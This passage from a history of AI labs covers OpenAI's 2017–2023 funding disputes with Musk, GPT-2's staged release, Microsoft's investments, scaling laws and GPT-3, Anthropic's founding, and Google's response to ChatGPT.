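The lawyers may have turned a probable yes into a definite one, or Microsoft may have provided some extra help that summer for the one-against-one bot. When Nadella sent his congratulations, Musk promised to make sure people knew about Microsoft's help. That fits the second possibility, but he could just as easily have meant the 2016 discount. Neither possibility conflicts with Microsoft's refusal, which came later, after Altman had made a formal request and Microsoft's executives had worked out what it would cost them.

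### The failed talks with Musk

The founders negotiated over the planned for-profit for about six weeks after the match. Sutskever and Brockman wanted to raise much more than $100 million at the outset, because they thought the data centre alone would cost that much. Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares, the job of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. On 15 September, Musk had his wealth manager register a company for the planned business, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies.

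Five days later Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk and Altman to explain why they were hesitating. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent anyone from using AGI to become a dictator, and that the proposed structure gave Musk a way to do so. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and within two days Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk that they wanted to continue with it too.

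So the step that the Dota win was supposed to trigger did not happen in 2017. The people in the talks seem to have agreed that OpenAI needed far more compute, but they fell out over who would control OpenAI.

OpenAI still needed money. By January 2018 the founders had considered and dropped a public sale of digital tokens. Musk told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he could see only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's AI team. According to OpenAI, he had proposed moving the lab into Tesla with an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but the lab's staff didn't want to work there. In his reply to Musk on 31 January, Brockman still listed trying to remain a nonprofit among OpenAI's goals. He had also talked to possible backers and reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments", which is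 probably the simplest explanation for what the lab did next.

Musk left the board in February 2018. He told staff in a farewell meeting that he would pursue AI at Tesla, the only place he believed could raise enough money. Altman later testified that the departure boosted the morale of employees who disliked Musk's "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

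### A company with capped profits

Microsoft's executives knew by March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial arm. Scott wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew too. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project to gather talent so that the lab could then build a closed, for-profit one.

OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. Investors would share in its profits up to a limit, which for the first round was 100 times their investment. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. This structure was meant to attract investors without promising them all the wealth that AGI might produce. As Microsoft prepared to invest in July 2019, its finance chief, Amy Hood, remarked that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

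Altman told Musk in December 2018 that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth, so an immediate cash crisis does not explain the for-profit arm. The founders wanted to spend on a scale that their existing funds could not support. Musk thought even these plans were too small. He wrote on 26 December that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

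OpenAI Five won two of three exhibition games in the summer of 2018, losing the third after an online audience chose a terrible set of heroes for it. It then lost to professional teams at that year's championship. Its greatest success came on 13 April 2019, a month after OpenAI announced its for-profit company, when it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. The match used only 17 of the game's heroes, although Altman had hoped in December for an unrestricted contest. OpenAI attributed the improvement since the previous summer mainly to eight times as much training compute. The improvement strongly supported the lesson the founders had drawn in June 2017, but they had already reorganised OpenAI around that lesson.

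### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave a very different account in the lawsuit he filed in 2024. He said he had donated $38 million to start a charity and was blindsided when its leaders built a business that made them rich. In his account, the need for compute was at most an excuse for building that business. His lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury, "You can't steal a charity." The nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the business, but Molo compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

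The 2017 emails are awkward for Musk, who discussed leaving the nonprofit form in July, pressed for it on the night of the Dota win and had a for-profit registered in September. OpenAI also says that it sent him the announcement of the capped-profit company in advance, and that he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest. But Musk can fairly point out that when the talks collapsed, he told the others to stay a nonprofit or leave, and they told him they would stay. His agreement to a for-profit that he would control also didn't extend to one controlled by others. The admissions about financial returns give some basis to his suspicion of the founders' motives, even if the need for compute was real.

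The trial did not settle which account is right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never reached the claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity. The nine jurors deliberated for two hours before returning their verdict on 18 May 2026. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had three years to sue, and the jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). Musk called the verdict "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

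## GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–2021: staged release, Microsoft's first billion and the founding of Anthropic

In April 2018, two months after Musk left its board, OpenAI published its Charter. Two passages resemble the precommitments that AI companies began to make in 2023. In one, OpenAI, which was still publishing most of its research, said it expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. In the other, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

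The promise to assist a rival depended on a loosely defined condition. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. No test can measure that, because it is a forecast about another organisation's research, much of it secret. OpenAI would also have to judge whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help. The remark about publishing less came with no condition, so OpenAI could cite it for almost any decision to withhold something, as it did ten months later.

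### What GPT-2 could do

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict the next word. It writes by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and it learned from 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. Those pages were so varied that predicting the next word well required some skill at other tasks. For instance, some pages had French phrases beside their English equivalents, so GPT-2 learned to translate a little although nobody had trained it to do so.

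OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that GPT-2 set records on several tests without being trained specifically for them. It scored 70.7% on a test of identifying what ambiguous pronouns refer to, where the previous best was 63.7% and people score more than 92%. Its summaries and translations were far from the best available.

GPT-2's writing got more attention than its scores. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a news story. OpenAI had picked that sample by hand and admitted that getting a good one took a few tries. About half the attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but the model could do badly on technical ones, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The quality still surprised people who knew the field. A former OpenAI intern recalled in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s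 GPT-2* (2019) that in late 2016 he had searched a dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore released only a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size, and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It said this might be an early case of the safety concerns that the Charter had predicted. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model.

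### Staged release

In February, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it published the next larger version of GPT-2 and said it would release the family of models gradually, assessing the effects after each step. MIT Technology Review described this as a revised stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's final report, presents staged release as OpenAI's choice from the start. OpenAI probably worked out much of the plan as it went along, which is reasonable for an experiment, but outsiders therefore had no timetable to hold it to.

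| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Average credibility of its news stories (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. OpenAI thought that press coverage of its own announcement had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. Such monitoring works best on amateurs, who tend to plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that it could miss criminal groups and governments, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

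To test what a more determined user could do with GPT-2, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on the writings of white supremacists, jihadists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists. The model quickly took on each group's vocabulary and arguments. A detector built to recognise machine-written news was much worse at spotting text from these altered versions than text from ordinary GPT-2.

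The credibility scores in the table come from Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain. Each model generated 300 continuations of a newspaper's opening sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and a program cleaned them up without human help. About 200 people per model read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. One reader complained that a story described two nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but many others explained the errors away, and none said they suspected a machine had written the text.

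OpenAI said these scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the full model's stories were only slightly more credible than those of the 774-million-parameter version. The difference was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain expected it would be with more respondents. However, OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had already published. The larger jump in credibility came between the May and August models, and Kreps and McCain wrote up this study in October, after both were out. In an earlier study of hand-picked samples, available in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models in the same post that announced the 774-million release.

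When a developer releases a model in stages, each version looks only a little more dangerous than the last, so the developer can end up releasing the full model without any step seeming large. A fixed limit, such as a maximum credibility score for published models, would have avoided this problem, but OpenAI hadn't set one.

Outsiders' progress also made withholding GPT-2 less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he would publish his copy, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that replication was feasible. The chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers followed OpenAI's cautious approach instead. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back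 the larger versions of GROVER, their fake-news generator, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own model.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) reported. It did so because it had seen useful applications and no strong evidence of misuse, and because its research on detection and risks had given it more confidence. Detection remained unsolved, since OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text and the company had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9% or more. Although larger models had become public since August, OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give other developers a complete example of staged release. By then, that example was probably more useful than any protection gained by withholding the model.

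### Publicity, openness and what survived

Critics objected that withholding the model was bad for research and looked like a bid for attention. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only defence against a nuclear weapon, but that deception loses most of its power once everyone knows about it, which is why Photoshop did not ruin public life. He considered GPT-2 deceptive and not yet very good at it. For example, the unicorns in one of its stories had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. Zhang worried that other labs would follow OpenAI and end the code sharing that had made AI research so fast. He wrote that if OpenAI really thought a delay was necessary, it should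 commit to a release date.

The comparison with Photoshop is incomplete because editing a photograph well takes a person some time, whereas a language model can write thousands of articles unattended, so the public has far more material to be sceptical about. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied similarly to Zhang, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media.

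OpenAI responded to the criticism about open research by arguing that the field would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, as biotechnology and computer security already had, and that a delay gave people time to discuss them. It also shared the unreleased models with four research institutions under legal agreements so that outsiders could study the risks. The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is harder to judge. It stood to gain from attention, since it was recruiting and announced its capped-profit company a month later. But it had written the year before that it expected to publish less, and a lab that only wanted headlines had little reason to negotiate with research partners for nine months.

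OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing each generation of models so that society can adjust before the next. Staged release remained a standard option. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) lists it among several methods and gives an example of its failure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and someone leaked them after 12 days. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the worry was about hacking instead of fake news, but people in the field had been arguing about such decisions since GPT-2.

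### Microsoft's first billion

In July 2019, between the second and third releases of GPT-2, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI's search for investors predated GPT-2, as the lab was already planning a commercial arm in March 2018. Microsoft's decision is puzzling because it had turned down the Dota project, and Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had visited the lab and seen no immediate breakthrough.

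The best evidence is Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an email exchange from 12 June 2019 that became an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive while AI labs competed over "game-playing" stunts. He wrote that the labs had since used the infrastructure they built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. When he looked into the gap between Google and Microsoft, he "got very, very worried".

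Scott's example was BERT, a language model whose design Google had made public. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version, which had only 340 million parameters, because its computing systems were inadequate. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones. BERT-like models had just raised Google Search's score by ten percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked. Scott thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning.

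Google's result therefore alarmed Scott because his own engineers had difficulty copying it. The public parts of his email do not mention GPT-2, although the court redacted most of its four pages. The email also shows that the wins at Go and Dota had not impressed him. They may have mattered indirectly, since he thought the systems labs had built for games had helped them train language models.

The timing suggests that the exchange played a smaller role in Microsoft's AI investment than Confino (2024) claimed in Fortune, writing that it would "ultimately kick-start" the investment. The talks were probably well advanced by then, because an internal OpenAI memo from the same month already set out the rights that Microsoft would receive, and the companies announced the deal in July. Nadella forwarded Scott's email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, commenting that it explained "why I want us to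 do this". He seems to have already made up his mind and found in the email a good argument for persuading others.

Nadella gave another reason in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire reported his testimony that he and Scott had driven the decision because they found OpenAI's work on large language models, the GPT class, more promising than the alternatives. This suggests that GPT-2 played a part, but Nadella was speaking years later, after ChatGPT had made the choice look wise, and Microsoft was a defendant in the case. The two reasons are compatible, since BERT had convinced Scott that Microsoft needed to catch up in language, and GPT-2 was the best public evidence that OpenAI could help. A language model was also easier to turn into a product than a Dota bot. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, had suggested in early 2018 that the two organisations work on extending human intellect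 instead of beating people at games, but sensed little interest from OpenAI.

Gates disagreed with the investment and, according to Nadella, wanted Microsoft to build up its own AI instead of making such a large bet on another organisation. Microsoft made the investment but also did some of its own development. By early 2020 it had trained a model with 17 billion parameters, fifty times as many as the BERT copy it had struggled with.

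Hood was unimpressed by the cap on profits, but expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from selling it cloud computing than from its capped share. The contract supported that plan by making Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It also gave Microsoft a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion. Even if OpenAI never built AGI, Microsoft would have a large customer and the use of good language models.

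The deal also let Microsoft block some of OpenAI's decisions on its own. Changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

That veto weakened the Charter's promise to assist a rival. Dario Amodei, who led much of OpenAI's research and had worked on its safety, had made what he called the "merge and assist" clause his top safety demand during the negotiations. According to Tech Brew's summary of a 2026 New Yorker investigation, which drew on more than 200 pages of his notes, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any such merger. The memo from June 2019 supports his account. OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging, by lending staff or sharing research, but it would have found it hard to give much away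 after selling an exclusive partner the commercial use of its technology.

OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as evidence that the company's structure gave it good incentives. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 include neither the clause's promise to stop competing nor the condition that would trigger it. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further.

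### GPT-3 and the scaling laws

By 2019 OpenAI's founders had believed for two years that more compute would produce better AI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, turned that belief into a formula. They trained many language models, from tiny ones up to the size of GPT-2, and measured each one's loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next. The loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

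L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant fitted to the data. Each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), provided the model has enough training text. Similar curves held for the amount of text and compute, while details such as the number of layers made little difference.

The improvements were predictable but expensive. The exponent for compute was only 0.050, so halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to spend a larger budget. Given ten times the compute, a lab should make the model about five times bigger and train it on only about twice as much text. This was a strong argument for building much larger models, and it gave a lab's managers a forecast to show funders. The forecast covered only the loss, though, and couldn't predict which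 new abilities a lower loss would bring.

GPT-3 tested whether the scaling curve continued for much larger models. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the scaling study. If the curve continued, its loss should be about 30% lower than that of a model the size of GPT-2. OpenAI trained it on a GPU cluster that Microsoft provided.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) reported GPT-3's results in May 2020. Until then, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples to make it do a particular job. GPT-3 could often manage with an instruction and a few dozen examples typed in with the question, without any change to its parameters. On a test of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with only an instruction and 71.2% with examples. Under the same conditions, the higher score matched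 or beat those of models trained specially for the test. GPT-3 could also do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word correctly after one definition. It still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Including examples in the prompt tended to improve scores more as the models grew, which suggested that scale made them better at learning from a prompt. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a workshop where participants found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a bigger model and more text. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

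GPT-3 also wrote news articles that people had trouble telling from real ones, which was the danger OpenAI had most feared from GPT-2. This time OpenAI did not publish the weights, even in stages. In June 2020 it began to offer access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and get its reply. OpenAI said that the income would help pay for its research and that it could cut off customers who misused the model, which would be impossible after publishing the weights. The year before, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that bad actors might build a public interface for mass-producing text, which they called "a substantial threat" because it would let unskilled people do harm. OpenAI, however, could watch how people used its own interface.

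The change suited OpenAI's safety concerns and its finances equally well, so it is hard to say which was decisive. GPT-3's main new ability was especially useful for the business because customers could describe a task in plain words instead of training a separate version, which let one model serve thousands of them. Selling access to GPT-2 would have made much less sense. GPT-3 probably changed OpenAI's strategy by giving the lab a practical way to earn money, which it already wanted to do.

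In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, which let it build the model directly into its products, while other customers had to use the API. Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Microsoft's executives discussed the remark at a meeting in October, where Nadella told them to think about Musk's perspective.

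Microsoft invested again in March 2021, this time up to $2 billion. No published document from the talks cites GPT-3 as the reason, and Microsoft had held an option to invest another billion since 2019. GPT-3 is still an obvious explanation, because it was the main thing OpenAI had produced since the first investment and Microsoft already had a licence to it. The surviving emails are mostly about returns. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that he was happy to move significantly from the proposed terms and wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The public learned of this round only in January 2023, when Microsoft announced a much larger one.

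### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei and several OpenAI colleagues. They included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two authors on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the research on scaling laws.

Accounts differ on why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. When OpenAI announced the departures in December 2020, it said the group planned a new project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Dario Amodei rejected the common account that they left in protest at the Microsoft deal and the sale of GPT-3, pointing out that he had helped build and commercialise GPT-3. He said the disagreement was about how to do such things, and that it was more productive to pursue his own vision than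 to argue with someone else's. In an earlier interview with Fortune, he had described a group at OpenAI that came to believe, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, that models would keep improving with more compute and that scale alone would not make them safe.

Amodei's private notes are harsher than his interviews. He wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and he had been angry about Microsoft's veto. He wrote the notes at the time, but they are one side's record of a quarrel, known mainly from excerpts selected by a magazine. In the interviews, he had good reason to deny that he objected to commerce, because by 2023 Anthropic was itself selling access to its models and raising billions from large technology companies.

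The Microsoft deal alone probably doesn't explain Amodei's departure, because he stayed for about seventeen months after it. He spent much of that time on GPT-3, which suggests that he still thought he could do useful work at OpenAI. The accounts are consistent if he accepted the need for money but didn't trust Altman to decide what OpenAI would do with the technology. GPT-3 would then have made an existing disagreement more urgent by convincing the group that powerful systems were coming soon. It also gave them reason to think a new company could compete, since they knew how to build such a model and could tell investors roughly how much more compute would improve the next one.

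### Google's models stay inside

Google saw the same results and already had the expertise to build similar models. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind both BERT and the GPT models. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, they described Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that could hold a conversation on almost any subject. Google declined to release a demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. In May 2021 it showed a successor, LaMDA, at its annual developer conference, but did not let the public use it. The largest version of LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, not far short of GPT-3.

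Google had already released BERT for anyone to use and, according to Scott's email, used similar models in Google Search and in Gmail, where sentence completion was "getting scarily good". In those products, the model chose among existing web pages or suggested a few words that the user could ignore. A chatbot writes whole answers in the company's name, so the company can't attribute an invented fact to another web page.

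Safety was therefore one reason for Google to wait, but Google also had a commercial reason. It earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might reduce the number of searches and cost more to run than search. OpenAI had no search business to protect, and it had a large investor to satisfy. GPT-3 had been on sale for more than two years before Google offered the public a chatbot.

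## ChatGPT, 2022–2023: Google's reorganisation and Microsoft's ten billion dollars

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could type a question to a language model and get an answer. Google had built comparable chatbots but kept them inside the company. Within weeks its managers were treating the launch as an emergency, and within five months Google had released its own chatbot and merged its two main AI labs. Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023. There is good evidence that ChatGPT prompted Google's decisions. Microsoft was negotiating its deal months before the launch, although people often describe that investment as an effect of ChatGPT too.

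### An old model in a chat window

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a refined version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. OpenAI turned the model into a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements. Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several possible replies to the same message. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network to predict which replies people would prefer, and adjusted the chatbot to produce replies that this network scored highly. It had already used almost the same method for InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions.

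The extra training helped ChatGPT answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and turn down some harmful requests, though it also invented facts and could change its answer when a user reworded the question. Little of this was new to OpenAI's customers, who had been paying for closely related models through its API. Altman later recalled that the model had been available there for about ten months and that he had expected somebody else to build a chatbot with it. This is a little unfair to the customers, because OpenAI had long barred them from most of the interesting uses of chatbots.

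ChatGPT therefore showed much more about the demand for AI than about what AI could do. OpenAI did not expect that demand. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people signed up within five days.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to GeekWire. Analysts had estimated that number of monthly users from web traffic. At the end of January, Altman told Nadella in a text message that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI's computers could handle, and that the company had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

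ChatGPT's reception depended on more than free public access. Two weeks earlier, Meta had released a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and took it down after three days because scientists complained that it made up facts. ChatGPT also made up facts, but OpenAI offered it as a "research preview" for general conversation, where a wrong answer does less damage than in a tool for writing about science.

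Few people outside the project knew the launch was coming. Many OpenAI employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of it from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded he had probably not emailed the directors about this one.

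According to *Book review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had trained the first version of its own chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but had chosen to use it for safety research instead of selling it. If this account is right, Claude helped prompt ChatGPT's launch even though Anthropic had deliberately kept it quiet.

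### Google's emergency

In December 2022 the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had disrupted the work of numerous groups. Staff from research, the department that deals with abuse of Google's products, and other teams were to build AI products until a conference in May. The reporters had a memo and an audio recording from inside the company, so their account doesn't depend on anyone's later memory. Pichai later denied declaring a code red, according to *Google is now the best at AI*, but nobody seems to dispute that he moved the staff.

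Google's managers worried about advertising, which brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue. A chatbot could damage that business whether a rival or Google ran it.

Google changed its agenda within nine days, which was unusually fast for the company. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) described how Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, gave four employees a weekend to rewrite a presentation they had been preparing for weeks. They were due to brief the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives, on the safety of Google's products. Pichai had decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately, and Walker now had to persuade the council to drop its usual caution.

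Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had left their daily roles in 2019. In December 2022 they held several meetings with executives, reviewed the AI strategy and approved plans to add chatbot features to search, according to the newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. Brin kept coming in, and by 2023 he was there three or four days a week. ChatGPT was not his only reason for returning. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that Brin has said he felt himself "spiraling" in retirement and ended up going back to the office.

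The company also loosened its rules for launching products. A presentation from January 2023 described a "Green Lane" in which the employees who check that technology is fair and ethical would approve AI products more quickly. It also proposed that development teams do some reviews themselves, and that Google "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase".

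On 6 February Google announced Bard, an "experimental" chatbot built on its LaMDA model (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology on 7 February, so competition probably determined the date. Bard made a factual error in its own promotional video, and Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, according to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*. The error suggests that Google's old fear of wrong answers was reasonable, but Google still opened Bard to a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

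Later that year, staff working on Bard called the new pace "Bard speed". The Information reported that legal reviews of new features could start and finish in a day, and that the team now did in a week what might once have taken a quarter. Some employees found this invigorating, while others said Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up.

Google also became more secretive about its research. The Washington Post reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff in February 2023 to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. Google had published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI had built ChatGPT on it.

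### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023 Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that combining the talent in one team, backed by Google's computing resources, would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Dean became chief scientist, which Google called an elevated role, but *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cited two people familiar with the change who said he would no longer manage large teams.

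Hassabis has since given a more specific reason for the merger. He told Lichtenberg that even Google "didn't have enough compute" for two frontier projects, meaning two attempts to build the most advanced kind of model. This explanation fits the order of events, since the two labs were already working together on a model called Gemini by March, before the merger. Separate managements made less sense once the labs had to share one enormous training run. According to The Decoder's *Gemini*, they had begun the collaboration in the preceding weeks, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT, and were reportedly using tens of thousands of Google's own AI chips.

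Hassabis's explanation also suggests that Google would have had to combine the labs eventually. Models were getting bigger every year regardless of what OpenAI released, and two rival teams inside one company could not both keep increasing their compute. Alphabet had already been integrating DeepMind more closely. It had refused the lab more independence in 2021, and in February 2023 it stopped reporting DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", the businesses with less immediate impact, because other parts of the company were using the lab's technology. But there is little public evidence that Google planned a full merger before ChatGPT. The launch probably brought the merger forward and may have decided its form.

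### How much of this was new

Several of Google's responses revived ideas its staff had already proposed. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who helped build its early chatbots, had pushed for a public release and left in 2021 to found a chatbot company, Character.AI. Google had also let small groups try LaMDA in a test app since August 2022. It was already using language models to improve search results, and many experts expected it to continue doing so gradually.

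Pichai has said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later if OpenAI had not been first. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he told an audience in September 2025 that the product still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google. This is convenient for him to believe. When ChatGPT launched, Google had held back capable chatbots for almost three years, and it had a strong financial reason to keep waiting. But a delay of a year or less is plausible, because Microsoft was going to put OpenAI's technology into Bing anyway.

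The looser reviews and the limits on publishing are the changes that ChatGPT most clearly caused. Both came within about three months of its launch and reversed long-standing habits, and Google's managers connected the faster reviews to ChatGPT at the time.

### Microsoft's ten billion dollars

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new deal on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Court exhibits reviewed by GeekWire show that negotiations had begun the previous summer, before the chatbot's release, although the timing of the announcement made it look as if ChatGPT had prompted the investment.

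The $10 billion figure also predated ChatGPT's launch. Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, wrote in notes from 2022 that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott said OpenAI had to reach this target to justify Microsoft's next investment, possibly as much as $10 billion. Murati later testified that Altman had told her the same. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its business for corporate customers.

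The launch could still have mattered, because a company can walk away from a deal after months of negotiation. Press reports put OpenAI's 2022 revenue below $30 million. If the target applied to that year, OpenAI missed it by a wide margin, and Microsoft needed another reason to expect to recoup its investment. Tens of millions of people trying to use ChatGPT would have been a very good reason. However, the target may have covered a later period, and no published email shows Microsoft's executives making this argument.

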